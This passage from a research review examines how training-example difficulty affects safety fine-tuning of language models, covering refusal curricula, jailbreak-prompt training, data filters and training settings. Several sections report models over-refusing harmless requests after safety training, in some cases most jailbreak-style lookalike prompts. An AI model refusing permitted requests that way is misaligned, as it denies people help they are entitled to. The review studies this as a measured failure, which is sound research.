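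$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d).$$

The easiest pairs in each group therefore appear about twice as often as average, and the hardest almost never appear. Part of the method's effect could come from giving hard pairs less weight, which is close to what Gao and colleagues recommend.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav compared Staged-Competence with ordinary DPO and three simpler curricula. The table shows each method's harmful compliance rate as a percentage, averaged over three training runs and three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data.

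| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.2 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 84.9 |
| Ordinary DPO, random order | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Growing pool, one stage | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Three stages, random order within each | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

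Staged-Competence lowered harmful compliance by 13.6 points compared with ordinary DPO. The fixed order, the simplest test of ordering, accounts for only 4.2 points. The growing pool, which also favours easy pairs, lowered harmful compliance by 9.6 points in a single stage, although it did slightly worse than the fixed order with Llama 3. Kumar, Smith and Yadav did not train any model from hard to easy, or on randomly ordered pairs with extra weight given to the easy ones, so the separate contributions of order and weight are unknown.

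The method also helped against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests. Across five kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 37.4% with ordinary DPO to 20.9%. The gains were largest for types of harm that were rare in the training data, where harmful compliance fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with 16.5% to 4.4% for common types. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

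Some of the improvement over earlier preference training may come from cleaner data, but all five methods used the same pairs, so this cannot explain the differences in the table. Kumar, Smith and Yadav started with 92,840 pairs from two public datasets and kept 10,931. Without this cleaning, they would mostly have been sorting badly labelled pairs by difficulty. In one dataset, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two answers was safer. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had often preferred the more helpful answer.

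These results concern teaching refusal, because other developers had removed the safeguards from the starting models. When Kumar, Smith and Yadav repeated the comparison with the normal releases, they found little left to improve. The largest change was on one test with Llama 3, where harmful compliance was 6.7% after ordinary DPO and 3.8% after Staged-Competence, with one run of each.

### Training on a model's own failures

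In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) started with two Llama 3 chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They took 5,000 jailbreak prompts, sampled 64 answers to each, and had three classifiers vote on whether each answer was harmful. They defined a prompt's difficulty as the share of its answers that were judged harmful.

Gupta and colleagues left out prompts that produced no harmful answers, since these offered no failures to learn from, and prompts that produced only harmful answers, which left the model no safe answer to copy. For the eight-billion-parameter model, this removed 2,607 prompts that had never worked as jailbreaks but only five that always had. The remaining 2,388 were all of medium difficulty, as measured by pass rate.

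Most of the prompts in the "hardest half" were ones the model usually answered safely. The lowest failure rate in this half was 9.4%, or six harmful answers out of 64, and nearly two thirds of its prompts had a failure rate below 40%. Many of these prompts could have counted as easy with eight samples instead of 64.

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of each model on the hardest half of the jailbreak prompts or on a random half, using one of the model's own safe answers as the target for each prompt. They trained a control copy on ordinary harmless prompts. In two further runs, they alternated the jailbreak prompts with harmless prompts in the same style, such as long role-play scenarios with an innocent request. The targets for these harmless prompts were the model's own helpful answers. The table gives percentages. "Lookalikes" are harmless test prompts in the style of jailbreaks.

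| Training data | 8B: harmful compliance | 8B: over-refusal, lookalikes / plain prompts | 3B: harmful compliance | 3B: over-refusal, lookalikes / plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 / 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 / 5.1 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 / 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 / 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 / 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 / 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 / 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 / 43.5 |
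| Hardest half, with harmless lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 / 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 / 19.0 |
| Random half, with harmless lookalikes | 7.9 | 30.0 / 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 / 13.7 |

Training on jailbreak prompts alone cut harmful compliance to between 1% and 3%, but the models then refused 74% to 94% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks across two tests. Training on a random half of the jailbreak prompts caused about as many of these refusals, so the hardest prompts were not the main cause. Every jailbreak-style prompt in training made a harmful request and was paired with a safe answer, so the models probably learned to refuse because of the style itself.

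Adding harmless lookalikes removed much of the over-refusal, though it stayed well above its original level. Difficulty began to matter once they were added. Training on the hardest half gave about 3 points less harmful compliance than training on the random half, but 11 to 19 points more over-refusal on the two lookalike tests. Choosing harder prompts therefore made the model more cautious without clearly improving its judgement. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Fraser and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that a 3-point gap could be partly due to chance.

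Other work supports the view that the harmless examples matter more. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. To create training examples, they told the model to refuse each harmful prompt and kept its refusals. One attempt left 19.88% of the prompts without a usable refusal, and repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced that share to 0.20%. Developers often drop prompts without a usable refusal, although these prompts may be the hardest.

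After training on the completed set, the model refused 84.75% of the political test requests, up from 9.47%. Unsafe answers on three broader safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. This run did not isolate the effect of the hard prompts, and López-Ávila and colleagues do not claim that keeping them is better than dropping them.

A related comparison suggests that the effect of hard prompts depends on the harmless examples trained alongside them. Some runs dropped the prompts that had failed, and others kept them, paired with a general-purpose refusal. When the harmless examples used answers from an outside source, over-refusal was 15.2% without the failed prompts and 25.2% with them. When the model had written the harmless answers itself, over-refusal was 5.2% without them and 4.4% with them.

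López-Ávila and colleagues also tested pairs of prompts on the same subject, one asking for manipulation and the other harmless. Training on the harmless prompts from such pairs cut over-refusal on new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Examples close to the line between harmful and harmless seem to teach a model where that line is, but adding more difficult harmful prompts does not.

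### Moderate difficulty in reinforcement learning

For *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose safety examples of moderate difficulty. After a short round of SFT on 100 examples, they trained reasoning models by GRPO with four rewards scored by GPT-4o. The rewards covered whether the model's thinking identified the risk, whether the output was free of harmful content, whether the thinking and the answer agreed, and whether the answer offered something useful.

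To select prompts, Sun and colleagues sampled several answers to each and defined its difficulty $d$ as one minus the average reward. They discarded the easiest tenth and drew from the rest with weights

$$w \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(d-d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $d^*$ is the average difficulty of the remaining prompts and $s$ is their standard deviation. They used the same rule to choose mathematics, programming and general reasoning problems, which they mixed into the training to preserve reasoning.

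The rule mildly favours prompts of middling difficulty. A prompt's weight is 0.61 at one standard deviation from the average difficulty and 0.14 at two. If difficulty followed a bell curve in a large pool, the selected prompts would still have about 71% of the original spread. "Moderate" means close to the pool's average, so the same rule would choose mostly hard prompts from a hard collection.

The full method cut the share of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts from 46.8% to 1.6% in a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But the only test of the selection rule is a graph of the reward during training, which stabilised with selected data but not with random data. Sun and colleagues report no safety scores for a model trained on random data, and they did not train on easy or hard prompts alone. Rewards from different sets of prompts are also hard to compare, because easier prompts can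 raise a model's score. The selection covered both safety and reasoning data, so the graph cannot show which of the two made training more stable.

Over-refusal appeared here too, despite the preference for moderately difficult prompts. The model refused 4.7% of harmless test prompts on average before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts that look harmful and rewarded useful answers to them, over-refusal fell to 22.3%, but the share of unsafe answers on two safety tests rose from 1.0% to 4.0%.

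### Why the recommendations differ

The four main studies measured difficulty in different ways and worked towards different goals.

| Study | What makes an example hard | Examples used | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Models trained on other pairs favour the rejected answer | Easiest half or so | More helpful answers |
| Kumar, Smith and Yadav | The untrained model's answer resembles the unsafe one | All, starting with the easiest | Teach refusal to models without safeguards |
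| Gupta and colleagues | The model often answers the prompt harmfully | Prompts with mixed results, hardest half | Strengthen refusal in chat models |
| Sun and colleagues | The model's answers earn a low reward | Mostly near the average | Safe reasoning and safe answers |

The advice to drop hard pairs is compatible with the advice to train on hard prompts. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose ranking the model could not work out from the other pairs. Gupta and colleagues used prompts that the model had already answered safely at least once and trained it on those answers, so nothing in their data was beyond the model's capacity. The tasks also differ, because judging which of two helpful answers is better can require finer distinctions than learning to refuse.

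The easy examples in one study may be harder than the hard ones in another. Kumar, Smith and Yadav started with models that complied with 74% to 92% of harmful test requests. Those models probably gave harmful answers to most of the training prompts too, including many in the easiest third, so those prompts would count as hard by pass rate. Gupta and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model that complied with only 11.5% of jailbreak prompts, so most of its "hardest" prompts were ones it usually answered safely.

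Staged-Competence left over-refusal at 1.1% or less on XSTest, but this does not show that an easy-to-hard order prevents the problem. XSTest consists mainly of short questions with alarming words, whereas Gupta and colleagues found the worst over-refusal on long prompts that imitate jailbreaks. Staged-Competence also started from models that almost never refused, and it did not train on a large set of jailbreak prompts.

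These studies only partly support training on examples of middling difficulty. Gupta and colleagues improved refusal using only medium prompts, but they did not compare these with easy or hard ones, because they excluded prompts that the model always answered safely and there were almost none on which it always failed. Sun and colleagues favoured examples of middling difficulty but did not compare them with easy or hard ones on any safety test. The two studies that made direct comparisons found that leaving out or delaying hard pairs helped, and neither found that easy pairs did harm.

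### Whether safety taught this way lasts

Kumar, Smith and Yadav, Gupta and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all tested their models straight after safety training, without first fine-tuning them on harmless data such as Alpaca. Sun and colleagues' method protects reasoning rather than safety, by removing any part of the safety update that would directly worsen reasoning.

Safety behaviour taught with Staged-Competence may last better than behaviour taught with ordinary DPO. Fine-tuning on harmless data seems to damage refusal mainly at the start of a reply, so a model may stay safer if it can still stop after starting a harmful answer. Kumar, Smith and Yadav measured how much safety training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. They also forced models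 to begin with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Qwen3 8B then produced a harmful reply 60.0% of the time after ordinary DPO and 23.5% of the time after Staged-Competence.

Other evidence, however, suggests that an easy-to-hard curriculum could make the hardest refusals easier to forget. Hacohen and Tuytelaars found that networks tend to forget first what they learned last, and this curriculum teaches the hardest refusals last. But they imposed no order in their experiments, and the networks learned some photographs late because those photographs were hard. An example that comes late only because of a schedule may not be forgotten as easily. Staged-Competence also gives the hardest pairs in each group so little training that the model may never learn them firmly.

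A test of durability would have to control for over-refusal. The models that Gupta and colleagues trained only on jailbreak prompts refused so many harmless requests that they could become much less cautious and still refuse most harmful ones. Their safety training might then seem durable only because they refused too much to begin with. Comparing models that start with similar rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal would avoid this problem. The same test could also measure abstention.

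## Difficulty scores compared with other ways of protecting safety

A developer could feasibly filter new training data by difficulty, but this looks like a weak way to protect refusal. Difficulty scoring requires questions with checkable answers, while much of the data that weakens refusal is open-ended instructions. There is better evidence for scores that estimate whether an example pushes the model towards compliance, and gentler training settings can prevent much of the damage without removing any data. Filtering by difficulty is more useful for keeping a model honest about facts.

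### What a difficulty filter would involve

The simplest filter follows the version of Lu and colleagues' method that drops only the hard examples. A developer samples eight answers to each item from the model they are about to train, checks the answers, drops every item the model never solved and trains on the rest. For 10,000 items, the model must write 80,000 answers, or about 23 million tokens at the GSM8K average of 288 tokens each. If one graphics processor (GPU) produces 2,000 tokens a second, this takes a little over three hours, or about 56 hours if reasoning brings each answer to 5,000 tokens.

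Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Sampling eight answers per example therefore takes about as much computation as 2.7 epochs of training on answers of the same length. Measuring the starting loss takes only about a third as much computation as one epoch.

The developer can save work by moving to the next item as soon as the model gets one right. An item with pass rate $p$ then needs an average of

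$$\frac{1-(1-p)^8}{p}$$

answers, which is 1.1 for a pass rate of 0.9, 2.0 for 0.5 and 6.7 for 0.05. Items the model never solves still need all eight. If a third of the items had a pass rate of 0.9, a third 0.5 and a third zero, the model would write about 37,000 answers instead of 80,000.

Losing training material is a more serious drawback, because customers often fine-tune a model to teach it something it cannot do. If a company wants a model to learn facts about its unreleased products, the model will fail nearly every question, and the filter will delete nearly the whole dataset. Even among Gekhman and colleagues' general-knowledge questions, the filter would remove the 36% classed as Unknown and many of the 17% that the model rarely answered correctly.

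Some of these deletions would be useful, since the audit of SWE-Gym found flaws in most of the programming tasks that a small model never solved. But a developer could instead check the hard items for errors and keep the sound ones. Giving hard items less weight, as in easy-sample weighting, would also lose less than deleting them.

The filter is also hard to apply to Alpaca and Dolly, where refusal is most at risk, because much of their content is open-ended and has no clear pass rate. It would work well on GSM8K and MedQA, but in Cao and colleagues' comparison, training on those datasets left refusal intact in most models. Open-ended examples can be ranked for difficulty by their starting loss, but that loss partly reflects unfamiliar wording.

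### Scores for movement towards compliance

*DataShield* starts from the observation that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but have become more compliant in general. The method records a model's average internal state over harmful answers and over refusals of the same requests. The difference between the two averages is a "compliance direction" $v$. A training example then scores

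$$(h_{\text{target}} - h_{\text{own}})\cdot v,$$

where $h_{\text{target}}$ is the average internal state over the training answer and $h_{\text{own}}$ is the average over the model's own answer. To save time, the method replaces $h_{\text{own}}$ with the state at the end of the prompt, so the model never has to write its own answer. A high score means that the training answer lies further towards compliance than the model's own answer would.

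The researchers dropped the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest and compared this filter with four others. LARF compares the model's internal state on an example with its internal states on safe and unsafe examples. Bi-Anchoring and GradSafe compare gradients, and SEAL learns a ranking from losses. The table gives harmful compliance in per cent on one set of harmful requests. The scoring times are for 10,000 Alpaca examples with the closely related Llama 3 model.

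| Filter | Scoring time | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 61.75 | 80.50 |
| GradSafe | 6.5 hours | 58.25 | 78.75 |
| Bi-Anchoring | 3.5 hours | 52.00 | 71.50 |
| SEAL | 40 hours, on two GPUs | 42.50 | 53.75 |
| LARF | 10 minutes | 39.50 | 50.25 |
| DataShield | 30 minutes | 32.50 | 47.00 |

The filters ranked in the same order on two other sets of harmful requests. The model complied with only 11% of these requests before fine-tuning, and even with the best filter it complied three to four times as often afterwards. The comparison does not include a model trained on a random 80% of the data, which would show how much of the improvement comes from training on less data. It also does not cover performance on the new task.

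Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, did include random removal. They looked for training examples whose gradients resemble those of unsafe answers. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so they compressed each layer's gradient into two lists of 32 numbers, $u$ and $v$. The similarity of examples $a$ and $b$ is then

$$s(a,b)=\sum_{\ell}\left(u_\ell^a\cdot u_\ell^b\right)\left(v_\ell^a\cdot v_\ell^b\right),$$

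summed over the layers $\ell$ in the last four blocks of a small Qwen model. This made the method very fast. Processing all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection for training chat assistants, took about an hour on eight GPUs, or roughly five minutes of one GPU's time per 10,000 examples.

They removed the 20% of examples most similar to unsafe answers and trained four models on the rest. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over three runs, when an attacker added a string of tokens optimised to break its refusal. The "judge" is a language model that rated the safety of each example's text.

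| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's worst 20% removed | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Over-refusal and scores on most other abilities changed little. But the gain depended on how much data the filter removed. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the data for Llama 3.2 1B, harmful compliance was 39.0%, no better than without a filter. Tulu 3 includes refusals of harmful requests, and even at the 20% setting the filter removed about 40% of two collections that contain them. A stricter filter may remove too many of the examples that teach refusal. Because the training data includes these examples, the experiment measures both how well models learn refusal and how well they keep it.

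Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measure direction in the model's parameters. They calculate how one training step on an example $z$ would change each part $m$ of the model, and compare that change $\Delta W_m$ with two reference directions. One leads from the original model towards an unsafe copy and the other towards a safer copy:

$$\text{risk}(z)=\sum_m\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m}{\lVert\Delta W_m\rVert},\;\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle.$$

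They ranked examples from Alpaca and Dolly by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from across each ranking, and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. Two datasets, three models and two versions of the score gave 12 comparisons. In 10 of them, harmful compliance fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest. The riskiest and safest groups differed by an average of 49.9 points. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model also ordered the groups correctly for models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

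These results probably overstate how well the method works by a little. The score depends on which state of the model the researchers use to calculate the training step. They normally chose the state most sensitive to changes in safety, but switched to a lower-ranked one in a few cases where the first choice predicted the damage poorly. A developer with a new dataset could not make that correction without training on the groups first. Any score that can find damaging data could also help someone who wants to weaken a model's safeguards.

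### Comparisons with scores close to difficulty

Wang and colleagues included a baseline, Self-Inf-N, that resembles a difficulty score. It adds the logarithm of an example's squared gradient size to the logarithm of its answer length. In SFT, improbable answers produce larger gradients, so hard examples should tend to score higher. The table shows the percentage rate of harmful compliance after training on each group.

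| Model and dataset | Highest scores | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 48.4 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 36.4 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 2.9 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 22.9 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 77.3 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

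The score was a poor guide to damage. In three of the six rows, the highest-scoring group did less harm than the lowest-scoring one.

The middle group was the safest in three rows, but this gives only limited support for training on examples of middling difficulty. Ranking examples with a safety reward model, which has no obvious connection with difficulty, also made the middle group safest in two of six cases. Several of the gaps are smaller than the typical 5-point difference that Cao and colleagues found between random seeds. A middling Self-Inf-N score is also ambiguous, because it can belong to a short, surprising answer or a long, predictable one.

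Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the direction of an update matters much more than its size. Their risk score divides each update by its length, which leaves only its direction. When they skipped this step for Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the difference between the lowest- and highest-scoring groups shrank from 68.7 to 12.5 points, and the groups were no longer in order. They attribute this to short answers, which produce large updates but don't always do more harm. Difficulty also affects the size of an update, so a difficulty score may have a similar weakness.

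SEAL comes close to a difficulty score by another route. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight $\sigma_i$ for each new example, chosen so that a model trained on the weighted data also fits a set of safe answers:

$$\min_{\sigma}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_\sigma),\qquad \text{where } \theta_\sigma \text{ minimises } \sum_i \sigma_i L_i(\theta).$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the average loss on the safe answers, and $L_i$ is the loss on new example $i$. In the full method, one model trains on both safe and new data, and a second trains on the new data alone. If an example has a much higher loss under the first model than under the second, it probably conflicts with the safe answers, so its weight falls. To save computation, Shen and colleagues ran their experiments without the second model. An example's weight then falls as its loss under the first model rises, so the ranking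 is close to one by difficulty, as scored by a model that also trains on safe data.

This version beat random selection when the new data included unsafe examples. GPT-4 compared answers to harmful requests from copies of Llama 3 8B trained on filtered and unfiltered data. It rated the filtered copy's answers better 69.3% of the time when SEAL selected the data and 56.3% when the selection was random. With harmless data and Llama 2 7B, the figures were 52.6% for SEAL and 53.5% for random selection, so the loss-based ranking gave no advantage on harmful requests.

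Training on that harmless dataset, OpenOrca, may have done so little damage that there was little to prevent. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found harmful compliance of no more than 0.2% after training on closely related data. Training on Alpaca does weaken refusal, and in the *DataShield* comparison SEAL cut harmful compliance on that dataset by 19 points. But *DataShield* describes the full two-model method, so that result may reflect the difference between the two losses more than difficulty itself.

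A filter may be able to remove only parts of a risky example and keep the useful parts in training. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that dropping individual tokens from data with no openly harmful content gave better safety and better performance on the new task than SEAL.

Perplexity has also been a weak predictor when measured on the old safety examples. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), the perplexity of the safety answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with how well the safety behaviour lasted. Below a perplexity of 3, making the answers more natural brought no proportional benefit.

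### Easy examples that do damage and hard ones that don't

Difficulty describes how well a model can do the task in an example. This can be unrelated to the damage to safety, which depends on how training on the example changes the model's replies to harmful requests. In the Dolly dataset, DataShield scored a question about the assistant's views on parenting, with a long, chatty answer, as high-risk and a question about whether cats have wings as low-risk. A chat model can easily answer both, so a difficulty filter would treat them alike.

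High-risk examples in Dolly tended to be brainstorming tasks and open questions with long answers, while low-risk ones tended to involve sorting items into categories or finding information in a supplied text. Some high-risk examples were not entirely harmless, such as advice on faking a fever to miss school, but that advice is also easy to write.

Reddy and colleagues found signs that simple tasks can be riskier than elaborate ones. Their gradient filter removed 19.4% of a collection of school-style word problems but only 7.9% of NuminaMath, a generally harder mathematics collection. In another collection, it removed requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the usual rate, and problems involving calculus or differential equations at about half the usual rate. They suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers reinforce a habit of complying. A difficulty filter would probably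 keep most of the simple tasks and delete some of the elaborate ones. But these are only patterns in what the filter removed. Reddy and colleagues did not train on each type of task separately to check whether it does harm.

A hard example can be harmless if it has little effect on how the model begins its replies to harmful requests. This may be true of difficult medical exam questions, since training on MedQA did not weaken refusal in any of the main models that Cao and colleagues tested. Deleting the hardest of those questions would remove medical training without doing much to protect refusal.

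### Changing the training settings instead

Kim and colleagues argue that badly chosen training settings cause much of the loss of refusal. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches that contribute to each update. They trained for more epochs when gentler settings slowed learning. They also tried parameter averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's parameters during training.

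The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first figure is harmful compliance in per cent, and the second is a score out of 10 for following instructions.

| Method | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 15.96 / 4.46 | 18.46 / 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.62 / 4.89 | 8.08 / 4.67 |
| Rehearsal | 4.81 / 4.30 | 9.81 / 4.97 |
| Parameter averaging | 2.70 / 4.33 | 3.08 / 5.38 |

The best settings cut harmful compliance by more than half on both datasets, while the instruction score rose on one and fell slightly on the other. This is close to a comparison at equal gain, and the settings required no safety data or filtering. The harmful compliance figures come from matching keywords typical of refusals, which is cruder than using a judge.

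Better settings also made the models refuse more harmless prompts. The Llama model answered 80.5% of a set of harmless prompts after ordinary training on Dolly and 74.8% after training with the best settings. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 88.6% to 80.0%, while harmful compliance fell from 63.5% to 13.3%. A developer may also need several trial runs to find good settings.

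Parameter averaging avoided most of that cost, but the reason it works is unclear. Kim and colleagues say that it retains knowledge from the original model, and give the formula

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

With $\eta=0.25$, the value recommended after several were compared, the original parameters would make up less than 0.1% of the average after five steps, so the formula as printed does not explain the benefit.

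Developers can combine gentler training settings, such as a lower learning rate, with a filter. Wang and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduced the damage from every group of examples without changing which groups were riskiest. Other training methods protect refusal more directly. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) freeze the original model and learn small edits to its internal states, penalizing any part of an edit that lies in the directions linked to refusal. They report harmful compliance comparable to the original model's and competitive performance on new tasks. Another option is rehearsal. Alssum and colleagues found that two methods using stored safety examples kept harmful compliance below 2% on three harmless datasets. Unlike filtering, all these methods let a customer keep the hard examples.

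They mainly address refusal, however, and a model can become less honest about facts without becoming more willing to help with harm. Sampling a model's answers helps with honesty because it shows which questions the model cannot answer. The developer can then keep those questions and change their answers to "I don't know", as Gekhman and colleagues did.
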